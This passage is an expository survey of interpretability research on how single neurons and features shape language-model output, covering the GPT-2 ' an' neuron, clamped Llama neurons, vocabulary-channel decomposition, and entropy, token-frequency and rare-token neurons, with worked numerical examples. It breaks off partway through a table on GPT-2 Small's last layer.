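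Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, intervened on directions in GRUs and LSTMs trained to read between 1 and 20 tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens, followed by an end token. The networks keep a single count that goes up while they read and down while they respond, and they output the end token when it reaches zero. This is close to what the 2016 translation work had observed in one neuron, but here the evidence comes from interventions.

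Their method learns a rotation $Q$ of the hidden state and then swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two states, a source and a target:

$$h' = Q^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q\,h_{\text{target}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big) .$$

If $Q$ is the identity, this is exactly the early-output test. A nontrivial rotation lets the swapped quantity be a mixture of many neurons. If the swapped coordinates hold the count, replacing a count of 3 with a count of 7 should make the network produce four more response tokens before it stops. How well this worked depended on the architecture, its size and small details of the task. The match was very close in some cases and approximate in others, and in some the swap failed until Grant and colleagues allowed more general transformations than rotations.

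They conclude that these networks are easier to interpret through subspaces (sets of directions) than through individual neurons. The same could be true of the token-positioning GRU. Each of its roles takes up roughly a fifth of the hidden state, which is a lot of neurons for something as simple as a countdown. If the count is one direction spread over many neurons, overwriting those neurons would still delay the token by the right number of steps, which is what happened, but the neurons in the group would have no separate jobs.

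## Neurons whose output weights name a token

Lee and colleagues found the GRU's outputting neurons by multiplying each neuron's value by its output weights for the assigned token. In a transformer, researchers often leave out the value and rank the tokens by the weights alone, which takes seconds and needs no text. This ranking does not show whether the neuron determines the model's output, and researchers have tested that by patching, clamping or ablating some of the units they found. "Late" in this section refers to layer depth.

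### Reading tokens from weights

For a neuron $u$ with output weights $w_u$, the list comes from computing

$$s_u(t) = w_u \cdot (\gamma \odot U_t)$$

for every token $t$. Large positive values mark the tokens that the neuron raises when its activation is positive, and large negative values mark those it lowers. The neuron's direct contribution to a logit in a particular run is then $c_u(t) = n_u\, s_u(t)/\rho$.

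As before, this is approximate because removing the neuron also changes the normalisation scale $\rho$. Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $c = n_u w_u$ the neuron's output and $\tilde U_t = \gamma \odot U_t$. With an RMSNorm, the exact direct effect is

$$\frac{r\cdot\tilde U_t}{\rho(r)} - \frac{(r-c)\cdot\tilde U_t}{\rho(r-c)} \;=\; \frac{c\cdot\tilde U_t}{\rho(r)} \;+\; (r-c)\cdot\tilde U_t\left(\frac{1}{\rho(r)} - \frac{1}{\rho(r-c)}\right).$$

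The first term on the right is the usual formula. The second term, which that formula omits, is the rescaling of everything else in the stream.

Suppose the rest of the stream has a dot product of 150 with a token's column, the neuron adds 4 to that product, and removing the neuron lowers $\rho$ from 10 to 9.8. The formula gives a contribution of 0.4, but the logit falls by only 0.09, from 15.4 to 15.31. The error is much smaller for logit differences. If the rest of the stream has a dot product of 145 with a second token's column and the neuron adds nothing to it, removing the neuron changes the difference between the two tokens' logits by 0.39, close to the formula's 0.4.

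In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the formula's error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token. On average, the formula missed the exact direct effect by 49% of that effect's typical size. The error was zero in a version of the model they fine-tuned with a fixed number in place of the standard deviation in each normalisation. They did not measure single neurons, but a neuron's smaller contribution would not reduce the formula's percentage error, because the rescaling term shrinks roughly in proportion to the contribution.

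### The " an" neuron

In 2023, a team at a 48-hour hackathon asked how GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model from OpenAI, chooses between the tokens " a" and " an". The right choice depends on the word after the article, which the model has not yet produced.

In "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2", Miller and Neo had trouble finding any prompt for which " an" was the top prediction, and gave up on GPT-2 Small. They eventually found one for GPT-2 Large that ended in "picked", with a context that called for an apple. The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", the model predicted " a".

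The team first used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer as if that layer were the last. Through the first 30 or so layers, the stream moved toward " a". The logit difference then jumped toward " an" after the MLP block of layer 31. (The numbering starts at 0, so four layers follow it.)

Next they ran the "lemon" prompt and patched in activations from the "apple" run. Patching the whole MLP output of layer 31 recovered 49% of the logit difference between the two prompts, and patching only neuron 892 in that layer recovered 50%. The rest of the layer therefore added nothing to the recovery on this prompt.

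They examined the neuron's output weights only afterwards. These weights had a larger dot product with " an" than with any other token, and no other neuron in the model had nearly as large a dot product with " an". The tokens with the next-largest dot products included variants such as " An" and "an".

They also recorded the neuron's activation on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher the activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations " an" was always the top prediction. The trend was somewhat noisy, perhaps because a few other neurons also have fairly high dot products with " an" and can promote it without this one. The model also underpredicts the word, making " an" its top choice about 1,500 times in text that contains it 12,000 times.

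The causal evidence is the patching result, which comes from one pair of prompts. Patching in the neuron's value was enough to produce half of the shift toward " an", but this does not show that the model needs the neuron to output " an". The correlation and the weights suggest that the neuron plays the same role on other text, but the team did not test this by intervening on that text.

The team searched the weights for more such neurons, with mixed results. The activation of a layer 28 neuron with a high score for " though" tracked predictions of that word poorly, because the neuron also promotes " however". The team then searched for exclusive pairs, in which the neuron scores far higher for one token than for any other, and no other neuron scores high for that token. Activation tracked prediction well in the five best pairs.

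The logit lens suggested that layer 31 produces nearly the whole shift toward " an", but restoring that layer recovered only half of it. The team guessed that later layers still add to " a" in the "lemon" run. The larger open question was what activates the neuron. Its input weights are also similar to the " an" direction, so it seems partly to amplify a preference already in the residual stream, but the origin of that preference is unexplained.

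### Where the preference for " an" comes from

Two studies of newer models suggest an answer. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a speaker would continue with "an accountant". Models of every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters chose " a" more than 80% of the time when it was the right article. Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose " an" that often when it was right, and the two smallest models always answered " a" instead.

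Hanna and Ameisen intervened on transcoder features instead of neurons. In the largest model, features for "accountant" are already active at the word "is", before the model has produced the article. Setting such features to zero lowered the probability of " an" in examples the models got right, and multiplying them by five raised it considerably in examples they got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was " a", which the models favour by default.

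They then repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the features lowered the probability of the correct article about as often as it raised it. The "accountant" features therefore work largely through other features that promote " a" or " an" directly. The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large also seems to promote its token directly.

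Selecting units by their token lists can miss units that contribute to the next token indirectly. Searching the weights for " an" would find the units that promote the article directly, but not the "accountant" features that help cause the model to output it.

The model must also encode that "accountant" starts with a vowel sound. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found that three small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models store this information along a single direction in their token embeddings, the input vectors that represent each token. They fitted the direction on words whose spelling matches their sound, and it correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", across the three models.

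To test whether the direction has a causal effect, Kim and Lee made 500 artificial embeddings and varied only their component along it. They placed these embeddings as unknown words in a Chinese sentence that the model had to translate into English. As the component moved from a typical consonant value to a typical vowel value, the preferred article changed from " a" to " an". They also found that before producing an article, the models already predict the word that will follow it, and that word's sound determines the article. A similar mechanism probably activates the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large, but neither study examined that model.

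### The "dog" neuron in Llama

Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, used the unembedding matrix to decode all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B in under eight seconds. However, he decoded a different set of weights. Neurons in Llama models have two input vectors, and the activation is

$$n_u = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\;(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the normalised residual stream and Swish is a smooth function that is near zero for most negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Davies decoded $w_{\text{in}}$, the "up-projection" weights. A token list made from these describes what the neuron responds to. It reveals what the neuron promotes only if the neuron reads and writes similar directions.

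To find a neuron for a given token, Davies divided the token's decoded probability by the average of the neuron's 100 highest token probabilities. Neuron 1,442 in layer 26 had a high ratio for "dog", and its top tokens also included "puppy" and words for dog in other languages. Neuron 313 in layer 32, the last layer, had a high ratio for "California".

He tested both by clamping, which fixes a neuron's value regardless of the input. After "My favourite animal is", strongly negative values of the "dog" neuron reduced the probability of "dog" to zero, and strongly positive ones raised it above 0.9. In the chat version of the model, he fixed the neuron at 145 and asked the model for its favourite animal. The unclamped model named elephants, cats, sloths and sometimes dogs, while the clamped model always talked about dogs.

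The "California" neuron behaved the opposite way. After "I live in", the probability of "California" rose to nearly 1 when the neuron was clamped to a strongly negative value. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) offers an explanation, based on comparing the input and output weights of neurons in twelve models, including this one. In early and middle layers, a neuron's output weights tend to point in a similar direction to $w_{\text{in}}$, so the neuron adds more of what it detects. In the last few layers, they tend to point the opposite way, so the neuron removes some of what it detects. A last-layer neuron with opposing weights would respond to "California" but promote it only when the neuron's activation is negative. Alternatively, if Davies clamped the up-projection value before it was multiplied by the gate,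 the gate could have flipped the sign, because Swish can be slightly negative.

Clamping at such values shows that the neuron can control the output, but doesn't show that it normally does. Davies calls 145 arbitrarily high, and his sweeps ran from −500 to 500. The experiment also lacks a control in which random neurons are clamped at the same values. Many neurons might damage the output if clamped at 145, although few would likely make every answer about dogs.

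The method works best for common, single-token concepts. When Davies looked for a "Dumbledore" neuron, he found one for "wizard", and clamping it made the model talk about wizards in general. He did find a neuron specific to "Sherlock Holmes". Fine-tuning a model for chat left the top token unchanged for 75.4% of neurons.

### Splitting a neuron into several lists

Most neurons have less clear lists than the " an" and "dog" neurons. Many have several unrelated functions, and their lists mix the tokens of all of them. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, a method that splits one neuron's weight vector into several directions with cleaner lists, again without running the model on text.

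ROTATE relies on *kurtosis*, a measure of how much a distribution depends on extreme values. If $z_t$ is the dot product of a direction with token $t$'s unembedding column, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, then

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 .$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose a direction raises 100 tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary by 10 and changes the rest by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The kurtosis of these changes is about 16. A high kurtosis thus indicates that a direction acts strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the rest. Earlier researchers had identified neurons that encode a single concept in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the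 same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

For a weight vector $w$, ROTATE searches for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda\,\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \frac{w\cdot v}{\|w\|\,\|v\|},$$

where $z$ now holds the token values for $v$. The first term rewards a sharp token list. The second keeps $v$ close to the original weights, since otherwise the search could settle on any sharp direction whether or not the neuron uses it. Avrahamy and colleagues call the result a vocabulary channel. They then mask the tokens that stand out in this channel, so that the next search finds something else, and repeat the procedure 50 times.

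The tests covered 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two in Gemma-2-2B-it. In the input test, another language model wrote texts that matched a channel's description. For 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the layer, these texts activated the neuron significantly more than unrelated texts did. The best comparison method, which used features from sparse autoencoders, reached 34% to 49%.

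Avrahamy and colleagues also ablated single channels by subtracting them from the neuron's weights. On inputs that matched a channel, removing that channel drove the activation toward zero, while removing a different one left it almost unchanged. Part of this contrast follows from how they matched inputs to channels. They matched each input to the channel with which it had the largest dot product, and that dot product is one of the two factors that determine how much activation the ablation removes.

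The output-side test inserted the neuron's output weights into a prompt that leads the model to put a vector into words. Removing a channel cut the frequency of its tokens in the model's answers by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel of the same neuron raised that frequency by 14% to 24% on average, with wide variation. This shows that the channels can be separated within the weights. It is less direct evidence about next-token prediction, because the test decodes a weight vector in isolation and does not measure what happens when the neuron fires in ordinary text.

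### Prediction and suppression neurons

The same statistics can sort every neuron in a model by the shape of its token list. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, defined three types:

- A *prediction neuron* has high kurtosis and positive skew, so it raises a small set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. One such neuron raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which usually stand for years.
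- A *suppression neuron* has high kurtosis and negative skew, so it lowers a small set. One lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis.
- A *partition neuron* has high variance and shifts most of the vocabulary, for instance by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that do not.

Skew is the average cube of the standardised values, so its sign shows which side the extreme values are on. In the example with 100 raised tokens, the skew is about 1.5. If the neuron lowered those tokens by 10 instead, the kurtosis would stay at 16 and the skew would be −1.5.

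In five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starts, prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the layers, and suppression neurons abruptly outnumber them near the end. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The pattern is not a side effect of sharing one matrix for embedding and unembedding, because GPT-2 does this while Pythia uses two separate matrices.

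*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) extended the count to eleven models and added Microsoft's Phi family. Prediction neurons are most common at about 85% of depth, close to where the " an" neuron is in GPT-2 Large, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the final layers. In Phi models, prediction neurons reach almost 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%, at least three times the densities in Pythia and five times those in GPT-2.

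Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire much more often when the next token is one whose probability they lower. A neuron that suppresses years, for example, is most active just before a year. Anyone who selected neurons by how well they predict the next token would conclude that this neuron causes the model to output a year, when its direct effect is to make a year less likely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons fire when a token is plausible but uncertain, and that many neurons, some raising the token's probability and others lowering it, together produce a better calibrated estimate.

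Lad and colleagues found some evidence for this idea in words ending in "-ing". They trained classifiers on the activations of prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to tell whether the next token would be "ing". The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons. Groups of neurons did better than any one alone, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. The classifiers show how much information the neurons carry about the ending, but Lad and colleagues did not ablate the neurons to test how the prediction depends on them.

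The names "prediction neuron" and "suppression neuron" are less reliable in gated models such as Llama, because which one applies depends on the sign of the neuron's activation. In GPT-2, activations are positive or only slightly negative, so the sign of a neuron's weights almost fully determines whether it promotes or suppresses a token. A gated neuron can have a large negative activation, which reverses its effect on every token. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 30 of OLMo-7B that promotes "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if positive. Another neuron, in layer 31, mostly suppresses "again" but reinforces it in some contexts where the word is plausible.

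Lad and colleagues divide a model's processing into four stages and treat the two types of neuron as signs of the last two, in which the model first forms candidate predictions and then sharpens them. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for such stages in models that run a block of layers several times before producing a token. They compared these models' attention patterns and the accuracy of each layer's intermediate predictions with those of ordinary transformers. In models converted from ordinary transformers, the layers that run only once, at the beginning and the end, handle the first and last stages, while the repeated block cycles through the middle ones. Ouro has no layers that run only once, and its attention patterns in each pass roughly follow those of a Llama model over its full depth. These measurements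 concern whole layers, so they do not show where the two types of neuron are.

Some neurons affect the output even though their output weights have almost the same direct effect on every token's logit. The best known are the entropy neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues found act mainly by changing the scale of the final normalisation.

### Testing whether token lists predict effects

A token list describes only a unit's direct effect. The total effect of a unit several layers before the end can be quite different, so researchers have checked the lists against interventions on large samples. The main tests were on learned features, whose token lists are calculated the same way.

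Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each sparse autoencoder feature two scores, both based on the 20 top tokens in its list. The *input score* is the fraction of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that also appear in the list. For the *output score*, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. They then took the listed token with the best rank $r$ and its probability $p$, and computed

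$$S_{\text{out}} = \Big(1-\frac{r}{V}\Big)\,p\;\Big|_{\text{amplified}} \;-\; \Big(1-\frac{r}{V}\Big)\,p\;\Big|_{\text{original}} .$$

A high output score means that amplifying the feature makes a token from its list likely. Computing the score takes only one run of the model per feature, but it requires intervening on the model rather than just reading its weights.

In Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, features in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while the reverse is true in the last third. Few features score highly on both. A feature's token list alone is a poor guide to its effect on the output, because features with equally clear lists can have very different output scores. For example, a feature in layer 8 has five spellings of "primary" at the top of its list and an output score of 0.000005, while a feature in layer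 22 has five forms of "hair" and an output score of 0.808. Amplifying the "hair" feature led the model to write fluently about hair, but amplifying the "primary" feature did nothing until the model started repeating "school", as though the previous word had been "primary".

Depth explains much of this difference but not all of it. Even among late-layer features, some token lists describe the effect of steering much better than others. Arad and colleagues measured how often tokens from a feature's list appeared in the steered text. Later-layer features averaged about 0.8 listed tokens per text, while those with the highest output scores averaged between 1.1 and 1.4.

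They report that selection by output score makes steering two to three times better on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. That comparison is with results the benchmark's creators published earlier. The gain from selection itself is smaller. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered runs, the best threshold raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, a factor of about 1.9, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31, a factor of about 1.2.

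Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a case in which the token list and the activating texts together are not enough to identify the cause. A model answers "Green" when asked for the colour of grass. Two of its active features, in similar middle layers, both respond to the word "green" and have lists full of "green" tokens, but inhibiting only one of them changes the answer, to "Red".

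Feature B, the causal one, feeds into later features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while feature A feeds into features for the numerical colour codes that web pages use. The researchers predicted that feature A would matter if they asked the model for the code instead of the word, and inhibiting feature A did change the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

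To see whether this generalises, they assembled 10 groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when they inhibited it. They then asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to have an effect, and varied the information it received. For downstream connections, they listed the later features to which each candidate connects most strongly, weighting each connection by how the two features activate together in real text. The normalised rank of the true cause is 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes last:

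| Information about each feature | Normalised rank of the causal feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and its top tokens | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random guessing would average 0.5. In a group of four, 0.457 corresponds to an average position of about 2.4, and 0.355 to about 2.1. Adding the token lists made almost no difference, while adding downstream connections improved the ranking modestly. The ranking was still far from reliable.

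The sample is small, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary. The researchers also chose features with similar token lists, which makes it harder to tell the features apart by their lists. Among features picked at random, the lists would surely eliminate many candidates. The result applies best to features in the middle layers, which can still affect the output through many routes. For a neuron in the last layer, the token list can be wrong only because of the sign and size of the activation or the final normalisation.

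## Last-layer neurons that change confidence

Entropy neurons have no useful token list, but they still change the output a good deal. They make the model more or less sure of its prediction, and usually leave the top token as it was. Their name comes from the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t .$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. In this section, "late" refers to layer depth, and all the neurons below are in the last MLP block.

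In 2023, Katz and Belinkov noticed these neurons in GPT-2 and guessed that they add a constant bias. Gurnee and colleagues found them again, named them, and showed that increasing their activation changes the entropy more than increasing the activation of other neurons. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues then worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

### How an entropy neuron works

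1. The neuron fires and adds a long vector to the residual stream. Nearly all of this vector lies in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost nothing.
2. The stream is now longer, but its dot products with the tokens' unembedding columns have hardly changed.
3. The final normalisation divides the stream by a scale that grows with its length.
4. All the logits shrink by about the same factor, so the probabilities move closer together.

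If the neuron's output $n_u w_u$ is perpendicular to the rest of the stream $r$, the factor in the last step is

$$s = \frac{\|r\|}{\sqrt{\|r\|^2 + n_u^2\,\|w_u\|^2}} .$$

Multiplying every logit by $s$ has the same effect as setting a chatbot's temperature to $1/s$. If the stream already has a component opposite to the neuron's direction, the neuron shortens the stream and makes the model more confident.

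It is surprising that some directions in the residual stream have almost no direct effect on the logits, since a model could use them to carry information about tokens. Stolfo and colleagues found them with a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix, which ranks perpendicular directions by how strongly the matrix scales them. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 such directions, the scaling falls sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the last dozen or so, which the researchers call an effective null space.

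They found the neurons by looking for large output weights and a low variance, across the vocabulary, of the cosine between $w_u$ and each token's column. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful for something. A neuron with zero variance would shift every logit equally, which changes no probability.

### A three-token example

Suppose a model has three tokens and a residual stream with four coordinates. Each token's unembedding column has one nonzero entry, 2.25, at that token's own coordinate, and the fourth coordinate has no token. An RMSNorm with a gain of 1 comes just before the unembedding. If the stream is $(8, 4, 1, 0)$, the RMSNorm divides it by $\sqrt{81/4} = 4.5$, and the logits are 4, 2 and 0.5.

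An entropy neuron now adds 12 to the fourth coordinate. This raises the scale to $\sqrt{225/4} = 7.5$ and shrinks every logit to 0.6 times its old value. For comparison, an ordinary neuron adds 5 to the second coordinate instead.

| | Neither neuron | Entropy neuron | Ordinary neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream | (8, 4, 1, 0) | (8, 4, 1, 12) | (8, 9, 1, 0) |
| Scale | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6.04 |
| Logits | 4, 2, 0.5 | 2.4, 1.2, 0.3 | 2.98, 3.35, 0.37 |
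| Probabilities | 0.858, 0.116, 0.026 | 0.702, 0.212, 0.086 | 0.396, 0.575, 0.029 |
| Entropy | 0.476 | 0.788 | 0.788 |

Both neurons raise the entropy by the same amount, but only the ordinary one changes the top token.

The example also shows why a model might learn such a neuron. The training loss at each position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The entropy neuron raises the loss by 0.20 if the first token comes next, and lowers it by 0.60 or 1.20 if the second or third does. So the neuron lowers the average loss if the model is confidently wrong often enough for these reductions to outweigh the small increase when it is right.

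In real models, the top token can still change because the unembedding matrix only approximately ignores the directions these neurons write to. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also adds a fixed vector after the division. That vector's contribution to the logits stays the same when the other contributions shrink, so it has relatively more influence.

### Freezing the normalisation

To measure how much of a neuron's effect goes through the normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron twice, once letting the model recompute the normalisation scale and once holding the scale at its original value. In the three-token example, removing the entropy neuron with the scale free restores the logits to 4, 2 and 0.5. With the scale frozen at 7.5, the logits stay at 2.4, 1.2 and 0.3, so the neuron appears to have no effect.

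In GPT-2 Small, the researchers compared six entropy neurons with 100 random last-layer neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. They averaged the absolute change in loss so increases and decreases could not cancel. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed a large part of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases most of it.

They also ablated last-layer neurons of LLaMA2 7B on 4,000 tokens and measured how much the entropy changed and how often the top prediction changed. Ablating a distinct group of neurons changed the entropy a lot but rarely changed the top prediction. These were the neurons whose effect depends on the normalisation.

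The study covers seven models. The normalisation accounts for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. In those models, more than half of the effect must reach the logits in some other way, so "changes confidence without choosing the token" describes the neurons less well. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may be one reason for the difference. Of two otherwise identical Pythia models, the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space.

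Neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small fits the hedging account. Limiting its activation to the mean slightly lowers the loss where the model was right and raises it where the model was confidently wrong. The neuron is especially active in repeated text, where the model can copy what came next the first time and is usually very confident. Limiting the neuron on the second copy of a repeated 100-token passage reduced entropy by up to 70%. For shorter repeats in natural text, the reduction was up to 20%.

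Disabling one of the attention heads that do the copying cut the neuron's activation from about 9 to 4. Replacing that head's output with its average over repeated text left the activation at about 8, so the neuron responds mostly to repetition, not to the particular token.

Baroni and colleagues also tested the mechanism in their versions of GPT-2 with a fixed normalisation scale. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss. In the modified model, these ablations had no effect, as expected if the neurons work by changing the scale. The modified model was also more confident, with average entropy down from 2.86 to 2.53. However, the same ablations also had less effect in a control model that kept its normalisation and received only the extra training, so the training accounts for part of the neurons' loss of function. Baroni and colleagues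 suspect that other factors also contribute to the overconfidence.

Sparse-autoencoder features can work the same way. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined features that lie in the null space. Ablating some of them shifted the entropy far more than ablating random features did, and the shift was smaller when the experiment controlled for the route through RMSNorm. Ablating other features in the null space had a negligible effect, so lying in that space is not enough to identify a unit as an entropy regulator.

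Entropy neurons could plausibly explain why chat training changes a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after such training, and concluded that they cannot explain the change. That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because the paper compared the neurons' weights, and the same neurons could fire more or less strongly after training.

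### When ablating entropy neurons changes the answer

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested entropy neurons on prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They classed each answer as the one in the prompt ("Italy"), the one the model gives without the false statement ("France"), or anything else. Then they mean-ablated a few entropy neurons and counted how many answers changed class.

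Between 0.1% and 1.0% did, depending on the model. The change was small, but in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B it was larger than for at least 98 of 100 random sets of last-layer neurons. The evidence was weaker in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, where the change was at the 91st and 92.5th percentiles of the random sets.

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt, but their detailed counts only partly support this. Most of the answers that switched to the prompt's answer had previously matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge. In Llama-3-8B, ablating entropy neurons switched 6.2% of these answers, while ablating random neurons switched 0.2%. Of the answers that had matched the model's own knowledge, only 0.5% switched to the prompt's answer, fewer than the 0.9% under random ablation. GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B show the same pattern, but in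 Mistral-7B and Phi-1.5, ablating entropy neurons switched more of the answers that had matched the model's knowledge than ablating random neurons did.

The share of answers that changed depended heavily on the replacement value. In Llama-3-8B, setting the neurons to their averages changed 0.5% of answers, while setting them to three standard deviations above average changed 99.5%. In GPT-2, setting them to their averages changed 0.3% of answers, while setting them to their most common values changed 93.8%.

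Rescaling the logits alone could not do this, because it keeps them in order. The likely cause is the small part of each neuron's output that does reach the logits. Suppose the entropy neuron in the three-token example also adds 0.02 to the second coordinate for every 1 it adds to the fourth. When it adds 12 to the fourth, it adds only 0.24 to the second, which changes nothing important. When it adds 250, it adds 5 to the second, enough to put the second token on top. An entropy neuron keeps the top token the same only within a limited range of activation, and experiments that push it outside that range measure something other than its effect on confidence.

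The study also found that entropy neurons don't always have large weights. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that write into the null space have smaller output weights than the others, so Tighidet and colleagues selected neurons by direction alone.

### Token-frequency neurons

Even when the context doesn't help predict the next token, a model can do better than giving every token the same probability, because some tokens are far more common than others. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that the output distribution gets closer to overall token frequencies as its entropy rises. They also found last-layer neurons that help control how close the two are, and called them *token-frequency neurons*.

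If $f_t$ is the frequency of token $t$ in the training text, such a neuron adds approximately $\alpha \ln f_t$ to each logit, where $\alpha$ depends on the activation. The new probabilities are then

$$p'_t \propto p_t\, f_t^{\,\alpha} .$$

If one token is 100 times as common as another, $\alpha = 0.1$ multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 1.6, and $\alpha = -0.1$ divides the ratio by the same factor. Unlike an entropy neuron, a token-frequency neuron acts directly on the logits and can reorder them, so it can change the top token when the leading candidates have similar probabilities but very different frequencies.

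To find these neurons, the researchers again ablated each neuron while holding one quantity fixed, this time the component of the logits along the frequency direction. If holding it fixed removes most of the change in loss caused by ablation, the neuron works mainly through that direction. For the strongest neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, it removed about 60% of the change.

On ordinary text, neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M moves the output closer to overall token frequencies, although its weights suggest the opposite because they suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model tends to overpredict common tokens, even relative to how common they are, so suppressing them brings the output closer to the true frequencies. In repeated text, ablating this neuron raises the entropy, so its effect on confidence depends on the context.

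### Rare-token neurons

*Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) examines which last-layer neurons matter most when the next token is rare. The authors ablated one neuron at a time in Pythia and GPT-2 models, on about 25,000 tokens of web text, and ranked the neurons by the average absolute change in loss on rare tokens. When this change is plotted against rank on logarithmic axes, most of the influential neurons follow a straight line, and the effect of less influential neurons drops off quickly. A small group at the top lies above the line. These *rare-token neurons* make up 1.7% of the layer in Pythia-410M. The group is absent early in training and appears gradually.

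The follow-up, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), used a stricter definition of "rare" and found a top group of about 1%. The same analysis on common tokens gave no such group.

Some of these neurons raise the probability of rare tokens and others lower it. Selecting neurons by the absolute change in loss doesn't distinguish between the two. It would also select entropy neurons, because flattening a distribution changes the loss most for tokens that had a low probability. In the three-token example, the entropy neuron changes the loss by 1.20 for the least likely token and by 0.20 for the most likely. Rare tokens often have low probabilities, so some rare-token neurons may be entropy neurons. Freezing the normalisation scale during the ablations would show how many are.

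The second study also asked whether the neurons form clusters, meaning subgroups whose activations depend closely on one another. A standard clustering score was 0.27 to 0.39 for rare-token neurons and 0.15 to 0.19 for random ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of five models. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons are spread out. However, rare-token neurons scored higher in all five models, so the lack of significance looks more like the result of an underpowered test than evidence of no clustering.

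They also found that the neurons' activations vary together somewhat more than those of random neurons, and that no single attention head is especially important for activating them. Removing a single head changed their activations no more than removing a random one, but removing every head in a layer cut the activations by 45% to 50%.

### Routing in the last layer of GPT-2 Small

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a single last layer. Using 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, Balogh assigned roles to 27 of the 3,072 neurons in the final MLP block of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. Seven "consensus" neurons fire on most ordinary text. The other 20 make up what he calls an exception handler. One of these, neuron 2123, fires strongly on the 11.3% of tokens where the handler is most active.

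Balogh divides the 20 into three groups and reports the effect of setting each to zero. He measures this in *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss:

| Group | Neurons | Share of the layer's output size | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core: push toward words like "the" and "and" | 5 | 54% | +0.2% |
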